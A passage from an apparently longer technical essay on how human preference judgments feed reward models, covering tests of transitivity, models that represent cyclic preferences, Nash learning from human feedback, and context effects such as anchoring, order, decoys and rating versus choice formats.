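In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that weak transitivity is the wrong test. A person may have a consistent ranking at every moment but change it over time. Someone who moves between Condorcet's three rankings will violate weak transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference.

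They therefore tested whether a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices. Any ranking of three options agrees with either one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", and never with all three or none. The shares for the three statements must therefore add up to between 1 and 2:

$$1 \le P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

If someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 60% of the time each, the choices violate weak transitivity, but they could still come from transitive rankings that change from one choice to the next. Changing rankings can explain such a cycle only if the three shares add up to no more than 2. Shares of 60% add up to 1.8 and meet this condition, while shares of 70% add up to 2.1 and exceed it. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the supposed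 cycles were consistent with transitive preferences, as were the choices of nearly all the participants in their own experiment with similar gambles.

Michael Birnbaum replied in 2011 that choice shares can hide intransitive preferences. For example, a person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A half of the time, and the reverse the other half. They would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, so the three shares would add up to 1.5 and pass the test, although their preferences are never transitive. Birnbaum recommended analysing whole patterns of answers instead. His own experiments with gambles like Tversky's found few people with cyclic patterns, so the two sides disagreed more about method than about how common cycles are.

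Other gambles can produce cycles more readily. In *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna (2018) used lotteries in which each option usually pays more than the next. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each amount equally likely. All three pay $5 on average, but A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For some of Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern. True cycles can therefore occur in individuals, but they seem to depend on options that encourage a particular way of comparing.

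### Testing transitivity when people differ

Si extends the test of mixed rankings to groups whose members also make errors. Each person's choices may be partly random but must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. With three options, the pooled shares must again total between 1 and 2.

One application uses data from John Clithero's experiment, in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes, these shares would suggest that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare. The same shares could also come from a group in which about half prefer chocolate, half prefer fruit, and most prefer KitKat to M&M's.

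The second application uses judgments of which of two distorted images looks more like the original. The table shows how often sets of three options failed each test.

| | Snacks (680 sets) | Images (22,400 sets) | Random shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | 41.8% | 29.8% | 75% |
| Moderate transitivity | 10.7% | 3.4% | 50% |
| Weak transitivity | 4.0% | 0.9% | 25% |
| A mixture of people who each satisfy the strong form | 0% | 0.1% | 33% |

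The mixture fits better than weak transitivity with a single set of tastes, even though the mixture rules out more patterns. A separate task supports this explanation for the snacks. Participants compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences.

The failure rates also include sampling error, because each share comes from only 31 or 40 judgments. Among the snacks, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 votes to 13. Splits this close could easily be chance. The analysis is good evidence that differences in taste can explain most apparent violations. It does not rule out cycles within individuals, which pooling could hide.

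Failing to find a violation is also weak evidence of transitivity when there are few judgments. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that weak transitivity fails somewhere. The test rejects this assumption only if every set of three items is far enough from a cycle. For three items with a consistent order, if 60% of the observed judgments of each pair favor the higher-ranked item, the test needs about 106 judgments per pair to reach the 5% significance level. If 70% do, it needs about 26.

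### Cycles in judgments of AI outputs

Most human preference datasets cannot show whether raters have cyclic preferences, because a cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt and most prompts have only two. Asking raters to rank more responses does not help, because a ranking is always transitive. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses at a time, so no single ranking could contain a cycle, even if separate comparisons of the same responses would have produced one.

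Evidence from other fields is a poor guide to how often raters' preferences cycle. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) fitted a flexible model to matches in the computer game StarCraft II and estimated that more than 70% of sets of three players violated a strong form of transitivity. But players choose strategies that work against particular opponents, while responses to a prompt are not written to suit the responses they are compared with.

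In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, varying the wording and the order of the options. Even when the wording and order stayed the same, the models violated strong transitivity more often than a single ranking with the same noise for every item could explain. In one case, a model deciding whom a driverless car should sacrifice chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

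Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of consistent rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. They suggest that language models may contain several sets of values. The half-life questions make this doubtful as a general explanation, because fitting two models' choices took the equivalent of more than four rankings even though the questions have correct answers. Choices based on a single ranking can also violate strong transitivity if the noise varies from pair to pair.

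The study also fitted human judgments of the moral dilemmas, and fitting them took the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings. The judgments came from many people, so disagreement among them could explain the result. The findings about AI judges matter where developers use them to label training data, but they are not evidence about human raters.

### Models that can represent a cycle

A network can represent cyclic preferences if it takes two responses together as input and predicts which one raters will prefer. It needs a separate prediction for every pair, so comparing 16 responses takes 120 predictions. Its prediction can also depend on which response comes first.

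Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their General Preference Model. In its simplest form, the model gives each response two numbers, $(a, b)$, instead of one. The log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

$$s(i,j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the predicted preference doesn't depend on their order. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with $a$ as the reward.

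The model can represent a cycle by treating each pair of numbers as a point on a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ equal the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.87). The full model adds the log-odds from several such circles, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough circles, it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

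Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness. If three responses form a cycle on a single circle, no fourth point can beat all of them, since a point beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. More circles help, but for any fixed number there is some cycle for which the problem remains. Their solution is to add an ordinary reward:

$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + c(i,j)$$

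The term $c(i,j)$ has the same form as the General Preference Model. A response with a high enough reward $r$ can now beat every member of a cycle.

Huang and colleagues base this design on a theorem that splits any pattern of log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part scores each response by its average log-odds against all the responses, including itself, and the cyclic part is whatever the differences between scores leave over. The cyclic part can be large even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 2, 2 and 1. A, B and C then score 1, 0 and −1, so the transitive part is 1, 1 and 2 for the three pairs, and the cyclic part is 1, 1 and −1.

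| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, so the order is consistent. The cyclic part only measures how far the shares depart from the product rule. The cyclic part would be even larger in the spelling example, about 1.5, because the misspelled copy is so easy to compare with the original.

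### Whether better fit means cyclic values

Both teams report that their models outperform Bradley-Terry on standard benchmarks. On RewardBench, the General Preference Model raised the average score from Bradley-Terry's 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter language model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark, Huang and colleagues' model raised the score from 55.9% to 57.6% with the smaller language model, and from 70.1% to 71.0% with the larger one.

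These gains are not evidence that raters have cyclic preferences. A single reward score could get every comparison right on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the best of four responses. The improvement must come from something else, such as the extra parameters or the limits that both methods place on the size of their scores. Some changes to Huang and colleagues' design had effects as large as the gain over Bradley-Terry. In one version with the larger language model, removing a constraint on the cyclic part raised the score from 70.7% to 71.3%.

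They also acknowledge that the cyclic part may learn some transitive information. The two parts separate cleanly only if the cyclic part's vectors average to zero, but in a trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51).

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on datasets of cyclic preferences. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry predicted only 50% to 63%. A reward model ranks responses, so it must get at least one comparison in every three-way cycle wrong and could not have scored above 67%. However, the researchers had built the cycles themselves from UltraFeedback, in which an AI judge had rated each response for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They used different qualities for different comparisons within a cycle. For instance, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty.

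The preferences in the example form a cycle only when judgments of honesty and helpfulness are combined. On honesty, C is better than A and A is better than B, while on helpfulness B is better than C. A Bradley-Terry model could represent these preferences if its input included the quality the rater was judging. It fails because the data omit this criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. The experiment shows that the General Preference Model can represent a cycle, but it does not show that human raters produce cycles.

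What developers should do about a cycle depends on its cause. If raters used different criteria, developers can solve the problem by recording the criterion. If raters disagreed with one another, developers have to decide whose preferences should count. If one rater repeats the same cycle while using one criterion, developers could show that rater all three responses together and ask which is best. Tversky's students did not recognise their own cycles, so a rater who sees all three together might be able to choose one.

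### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers also need a way to train a language model when no response is best. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, treats this as a game between two language models. Each tries to write responses that raters will prefer to the other's. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the objective is

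$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The inner part finds the opponent $\pi'$ that does best against $\pi$, and the outer part chooses the $\pi$ that does best against its strongest opponent. Both players have the same options, so the solution wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any opponent.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. A model that always wrote A would lose to one that always wrote C. The Nash solution is to write A one third of the time, B half of the time and C one sixth of the time. Against A, this mixture wins

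$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.8) = 0.5$$

It also wins exactly half of its comparisons against B and against C, so no opponent can take advantage of it.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, the Nash solution mixes responses only when no single response beats all the others. They see this as an advantage over standard RLHF, which without a penalty tends to produce only the highest-scoring response, and argue that the mixture preserves minority preferences. But the mixture comes from a cycle among the top responses, so the solution can still exclude the preferences of a large minority. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of preferences. The Nash solution always produces the fourth, although nearly half of people prefer the other response in each comparison.

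Nash learning is therefore useful whether a cycle comes from one person or from pooling judgments, because it needs only how often each response was chosen over the other. It cannot correct for the missing criterion behind each choice, because it doesn't use that information. If the cycle arose because raters judged honesty in some comparisons and helpfulness in others, the trained model will switch between responses at random, even though a user who wants honesty would be better served by always getting the most honest response.

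## Anchoring, order and the options shown

Even when raters stick to one criterion, their judgment of the same response can change with the numbers and responses they have just seen, the order on the screen, and the other options shown. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent these context effects, because a response's score depends only on the prompt and the response's own text.

### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

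People who have just considered a number tend to give answers close to it, even when they know it is arbitrary. Psychologists call this anchoring. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the result. They then asked them to estimate the number, and higher spins led to higher estimates.

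In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether anchors also change what people will pay. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase. The table gives the average offers for five of the products.

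| Students, by last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $9.55 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 | $10.64 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 | $12.45 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 | $20.64 |

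Students with the highest numbers typically offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. But more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one.

Within a category, even the ratios were fairly stable. Every group offered between 1.6 and 2.3 times as much for the keyboard as for the trackball, although the difference in dollars grew from about $7 to $29. The order of prices was less consistent across categories. The lowest group offered more for the chocolates than for the trackball, while the other four offered less. Each group had only 11 students, so chance may explain some of this.

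Anchors could similarly affect the prices that Whitfill and Slocum collected for better responses. Rescaling each labeler's prices would remove an anchor's effect if the anchor multiplied them all by the same number, but not if it raised some kinds of price more than others or changed between sessions.

Ariely and colleagues explain their results by supposing that people have only a range of acceptable prices in mind. Someone might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the average wine and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls within both ranges, so the person might accept or refuse it for whichever wine comes first. Once they have agreed to pay $25 for the average wine, they have to price the rare one higher to be consistent. Orderly prices are therefore weak evidence that people had specific values in mind beforehand, because people may only be staying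 consistent with their first answer.

Unfamiliarity with the products does not seem to fully explain the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second noise, so they knew what they were pricing. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine later trials with noises of different lengths, the first group asked for an average of 40 cents and the second for 60 cents.

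Later evidence on preferences is mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large and remains so after corrections for publication bias. But *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes the results for preferences as inconsistent. The blog post *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes a study by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who repeated the procedure with common goods and found only very weak anchoring.

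Numbers that people happen to see may have no effect on their judgments. FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed attempt to reproduce such an effect on consumers. Ordinary anchoring still worked in that study, which suggests that people have to think about a number for it to influence them. For raters, the risk of anchoring is probably greatest when an interface asks them to confirm or correct a suggested score.

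### The same response in different sets

Anchoring is a form of assimilation, in which a judgment moves towards something that came before. The opposite is contrast, as when an average essay seems good after several bad ones. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* found contrast in judgments of proportions, which people overestimated more when the proportions in the experiment were mostly low. Both can occur in one task. In 1968, Marilyn Holland and Gregory Lockhead found that judgments of loudness moved towards the preceding tone and away from earlier ones.

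The psychologist Allen Parducci developed range-frequency theory to predict how a set of items affects the rating of each one. According to the theory, a rating depends on where an item falls between the lowest and highest items in the set, and on how many items it beats. For an item of value $s$ with rank $k$ among $N$ items, counting from the bottom, the range value $R$ and frequency value $F$ are

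$$R = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}, \qquad F = \frac{k - 1}{N - 1}$$

In range-frequency theory, the judgment is a weighted average of the range value $R$ and the frequency value $F$, $J = wR + (1-w)F$. *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, a set of notes on the theory, puts the weight $w$ at about 0.5.

Suppose a rater scores responses from 1 to 7, and one response has a quality of 6 on some underlying scale. The table shows the predicted rating for that response in three sets of five responses, with $w = 0.5$ and the judgment $J$ converted to the rating scale as $1 + 6J$.

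| Qualities of the responses in the set | Range value | Frequency value | Rating of the response worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.35 |

The first two sets have the same best and worst responses, but the response worth 6 is rated 1.5 points lower in the second because more of the other responses beat it. In the third set, a better response replaces the worst one, and the rating falls by almost another point.

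The gaps between ratings change too. The best response gets a 7 in every set, so its lead over the response worth 6 grows from 2.25 points to 4.65. A developer who uses differences in ratings as margins would record different strengths of preference for the same pair. Comparing ratings from different sets can also reverse the order of two responses. A response worth 8 gets 4.3 in the third set, less than the 4.75 that the response worth 6 gets in the first.

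Such a reversal cannot happen within one set, because a response's position in the range and its rank both rise with its quality. Comparing two responses directly has this advantage because the rater judges both against the same background.

*Being paid relatively well most of the time* cites support for the theory from judgments of sweetness, wages and personalities. Its own main finding is that people are happier with their payments when most fall near the top of the range. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies the theory to students, who may judge the wait for feedback by comparing it with other waits.

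Most of these judgments concern a single quantity, whereas responses differ in many ways at once. Raters also gave weaker preference grades as Meta's models improved, which suggests that they do not judge everything relative to what they have recently seen.

### First and second place

Even in a direct comparison, one response has to come first. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) studied this in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, using 100 prompts with two responses each. Some participants read the responses and others heard them in a synthetic voice. Both groups received the two responses one after the other, in an order that varied between participants. Participants rated each response from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number to avoid anchoring, then chose one response or a tie. After exclusions, 94 participants remained.

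Participants rated the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first, with no significant difference between reading and listening. This effect is small compared with the average gap between ratings when participants named a winner, which was 42 points for readers and 28 for listeners, but it is close to the average gap of 3 to 4 points when they declared a tie. Order could therefore decide many near-ties but should rarely reverse a clear preference. Side-by-side text may produce a different effect, because readers can easily move back and forth between responses.

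Developers can add order to the Bradley-Terry model with one more number, $\delta$:

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 + \delta)$$

A negative $\delta$ favours the second response. If one model's responses always came second, their scores would rise by the full size of the effect. Randomising the order prevents this bias but still shrinks the estimated reward gaps. Suppose the true gap is 1 and $\delta$ is −1. The better response wins 50% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second, or 69% overall, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.80. Developers could correct for this by fitting $\delta$, but only if they record the order, which the usual triples omit.

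Order can affect AI judges far more. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of responses in both orders. The prompt told it to name one response, and the paper recorded a tie whenever swapping the order changed its choice. This happened in 47% of about 42,000 pairs, close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce. The remaining choices contained some information. When GPT-3.5 also gave the two responses different ratings in separate prompts, the response it chose was the higher-rated one 62% of the time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the result shows how badly order can affect labels rather than how much it affects current AI judges.

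Broukhim and colleagues also found that people rate responses differently when they hear them than when they read them. Based on average ratings, readers and listeners preferred the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Many of the response pairs had close ratings, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with larger gaps. But the effect of listening also varied between prompts by more than chance would explain. Both groups gave longer responses higher ratings, and the effect of length was about 40% larger for readers. A reward model trained on judgments of text may therefore poorly predict what people want from a voice assistant.

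### Adding a third option

Economists call Luce's choice axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives" because it requires that other options not change the odds between A and B. Gerard Debreu raised an objection in 1960 that is now usually explained with an example about buses. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. A second company starts running identical blue buses on the same route. The axiom keeps the odds between driving and the red bus at 1 to 1, so each of the three options would get a third of the commuters. But half would probably still drive, and the rest would divide between the two buses.

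The same problem arises when raters pick the best of several responses. Suppose raters shown only a short answer, A, and a detailed one, B, split evenly between them. If the developer adds a close paraphrase of B, A may still get 50% of the choices while B and its paraphrase get 25% each. A model based on Luce's axiom would then score A higher than B by ln 2, or about 0.7, despite the even split between the two alone. This error arises because the model treats raters' impressions of B and its paraphrase as independent.

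Two other effects are harder to explain by similarity alone. In the decoy effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people choose A more often. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when the other options make it the middle one, such as a medium-length answer shown with a short one and a very long one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, represent these effects by adding terms to an option's value. With $v_j$ for the value of option $j$ on its own, its value in a set $S$ is

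$$u_j(S) = v_j + \sum_k v_j(k) + \sum_{k<l} v_j(k,l) + \dots$$

where $k$ and $l$ are other options in the set. A decoy $k$ makes $v_j(k)$ positive for the option that it resembles, and a close substitute makes it negative. The compromise effect needs a positive $v_j(k,l)$, because an option is in the middle only when there is one on each side.

With just two options, the log-odds of choosing $j$ over $k$ are

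$$(v_j - v_k) + \big(v_j(k) - v_k(j)\big)$$

The second bracket measures how the two options affect each other. With only one pair per prompt, this effect cannot be separated from the difference in value. With three or more responses compared in pairs, it can appear as a violation of the product rule.

| Effect | Fewest options a rater must see together |
|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number | One |
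| Assimilation to earlier responses, or contrast with them | One |
| Preference for the first or second position | Two |
| Similar options splitting the choices | Three |
| Decoy effect | Three |
| Compromise effect | Three |

Ordinary pairwise comparison therefore avoids the last three effects, at least within a single screen. They could occur when raters rank several responses at once, as OpenAI's labelers did for InstructGPT. Splitting a ranking into pairs afterwards would not remove them, because the rater saw all the responses together.

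### Decoys with realistic products

The decoy effect may rarely matter for text, because most demonstrations of it describe each option with numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with options that people could see, taste or recognise, such as fruit, hotel rooms and films, and found no decoy effect in any of them. The share choosing the option that the decoy resembled rose in three studies, stayed the same in two and fell in 14, partly because some people chose the decoy itself. In one study, adding diluted grape Kool-Aid reduced the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%.

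They then showed the same gambles in two ways. Some people saw the chance of winning as a number, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel, as in Tversky's experiment on cycles. In one experiment, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the second gamble in both probability and prize. A second experiment used smaller prizes.

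| Experiment | Display of the chance | Chose the riskier gamble without a decoy | Chose it with a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Number | 14% | 28% |
| First | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Second | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy raised the riskier gamble's share only when the gambles were shown with numbers. Without a decoy, switching from numbers to a wheel raised that share by 10 to 13 percentage points, nearly as much as the decoy did.

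One explanation is that numbers let people compare rates of exchange. Suppose three cars travel 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first car and the second, but $7,000 between the second and the third, which makes the second look like a bargain. People can't do this calculation with the taste of a drink. But having a number in mind is apparently not enough, because the decoy still had no effect when Frederick and colleagues had people estimate the chances on the wheels in numbers before choosing.

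Rath et al., in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, defend the effect by arguing that some failed experiments used decoys that were not truly worse than the option they resembled. But they also report that a 2021 study by Trendl and colleagues met the conditions the effect's original proponents had set, and found an effect of precisely zero with films.

Decoys are probably a minor problem when raters rank whole responses, because responses are much more like films than lists of numbers. But decoys could matter if the interface shows scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity beside each response.

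### A third response that changes the scores

An irrelevant option can also affect a reward model without changing any rater's judgment. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank colours in the order red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

If five people compare only red and blue and three prefer blue, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(3/2), or about 0.4 in blue's favour. When green is added to the comparisons, all five prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green, so red has seven wins in total and blue has six. If all pairs are equally common, the best fit now puts red about 0.3 ahead of blue, although the same three people still prefer blue to red.

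This follows from Siththaranjan and colleagues' result that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by Borda count. It can happen even if raters only see two responses at a time, because the third response affects the model's fit rather than the raters' judgments. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend Nash learning, which would choose blue because a majority prefers it to each of the other colours. That solves the problem of the irrelevant colour but ignores how strongly the two people who rank blue last dislike it.

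### Judged together or alone

The number of options shown also determines whether a rater can compare them. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets, and later to put a price on each bet separately. One bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payouts are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

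People often chose the safer of two bets but set a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards too little, which is a form of anchoring. However, their experiment changed both the task, from choosing to pricing, and the presentation, from bets shown together to bets shown alone.

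In an experiment published in 1996, Christopher Hsee asked everyone the same question, what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary, but varied whether they saw one dictionary or two. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the newer-looking dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the newer-looking one and $27 for the torn one. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

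Ariely and colleagues describe a similar study of political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. The first candidate did better when people judged the two separately, but the second did better when people judged them together, because they could see how large the difference in jobs was.

A rater can notice a spelling error or a rude tone in a single response, but an omission is harder to spot without another response for comparison. If one medical answer warns about a drug interaction and the other leaves it out, a rater who reads both can see what is missing, while a rater who reads only the second may think it is complete.

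### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise choices for 500 pairs of responses. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between the two responses in each pair, with "equal" as a third option. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and checked whether the ratings implied the same result as the choices.

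They did not match for 59.4% of the pairs, according to the paper's table. The introduction gives 58% for people, but the tables show that 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5. The table below lists the reasons separately.

| Result for people | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the choices only | 17.5% |
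| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

In about three quarters of the mismatches, one format produces a tie and the other a preference. The formats encourage some of these mismatches. A seven-point scale is coarse, and Bansal and colleagues apparently averaged each response's three ratings and rounded the result. Ratings of 5, 6 and 6 for one response and 6, 6 and 7 for the other would then both become 6. In the choice format, the "equal" button carried the instruction "use sparingly".

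True reversals make up 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of those with a winner in both formats. Even these may not be caused by the format, because different people gave the ratings and the choices. In the paper, when one extra person judged the same pairs in the choice format, they agreed with the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Ratings and choices agree about as often, 63.1% of the time when scored the same way.

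Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as comparing one person with a panel in the same format. This benchmark is inexact because one person's judgment is noisier than a panel's, so if format makes no difference, two panels of three should agree more often than a person and a panel do. Format probably has some effect, but the headline figure greatly exaggerates it.

The written explanations are better evidence that raters looked for different things when they saw one response or both. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about "peeling", with strict rules on length and wording. Raters who saw the responses alone checked them against the rules and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three who saw both preferred the second. One of them explained that it "manages to make a riddle out of it", while the first was boring. Bansal and colleagues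 also collected 1-to-7 ratings of both responses shown together. These disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, although the scale was the same. It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is noise without knowing how often separate ratings would differ if collected twice.

The evaluation format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people chose between these responses and those of an older OpenAI model, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's won 39.2%. When people rated the responses separately, the two were less than a point apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 553 prompts.

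With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model, the two models' ranking reversed between evaluation formats. The choice-trained model led 47.3% to 43.9% when the judge made choices and trailed 42.0% to 47.7% when it gave ratings. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so the reversal partly shows that each reward model had learned the judge's tendencies in one format. A developer who trains and tests with the same format could mistake these learned tendencies for an improvement.

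### One answer at a time

Chatbot users usually see one answer to each question, which seems to favour judging responses alone. This argument is sound for qualities that matter only if the user notices them. A slightly warmer greeting may decide a side-by-side comparison, but a user who sees only one greeting may not care. In 2004, Hsee and Jiao Zhang called this distinction bias. People comparing options overestimate how much the difference will affect someone who experiences only one of them.

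The argument fails for qualities that affect users whether or not they notice them. Someone who buys the dictionary with 10,000 entries will fail to find some words, even if it seemed complete in the shop. Someone who follows medical advice that omits a drug interaction may be harmed because nothing in the answer looked wrong. Comparison is the better guide here because it gives raters information that users lack. But it works only if one response includes the warning. If both omit it, only raters who already know about the interaction will notice the problem, whether they compare the responses or judge each alone.

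Raters also differ from users because they judge answers to someone else's question. Broukhim and colleagues could compare the two groups because their conversations came from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses to their own messages. Outside raters who read the same responses gave an average rating within half a point of the users' on the 100-point scale, while those who listened rated them about 7 points higher. The similar averages for readers are mildly reassuring about how raters use the scale, but outside raters and users could still disagree about which of two responses is better.

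## Judgments made without a settled preference

A rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question may never have thought about the subject before. The rater is still asked to choose, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the choice reflects a preference. If 73 of 100 choices favour response A, the model estimates a reward gap of about 1, but at least four different groups of raters could have produced that result.

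| The raters | Same choice if asked again in the same words | Same choice if asked in other words |
|---|---|---|
| All slightly prefer A and pick it 73% of the time | 61% | 61% |
| 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B | 100% | 100% |
| 46 firmly prefer A and 54 have no preference and guess | 73% | 73% |
| All pick A under one wording but only 46 under another, and half the data come from each | 100% | 46% |

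The groups show, in order, random error, real disagreement, missing preferences and preferences that depend on the question. Researchers can't distinguish them in the usual dataset, because each rater judges a pair only once, with one wording of the question.

### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before reward models existed. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) studied the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers changed so much that he concluded many of them had no opinion and were choosing almost at random. He called such answers non-attitudes, a term that the biographical article *Philip Converse* traces to a 1970 essay.

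Converse's test relied on the third interview. Suppose 40% of people hold a fixed opinion, split evenly for and against, and 60% toss a coin each time. Then 30% change sides between the first two interviews. All of them are guessing, so their second answers don't predict their third. The other 70% consist of the 40% with fixed opinions and 30% who happened to guess the same way twice, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be 40/70, or 0.57. Converse's data matched a model of this kind almost perfectly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, but the fit was looser on other issues.

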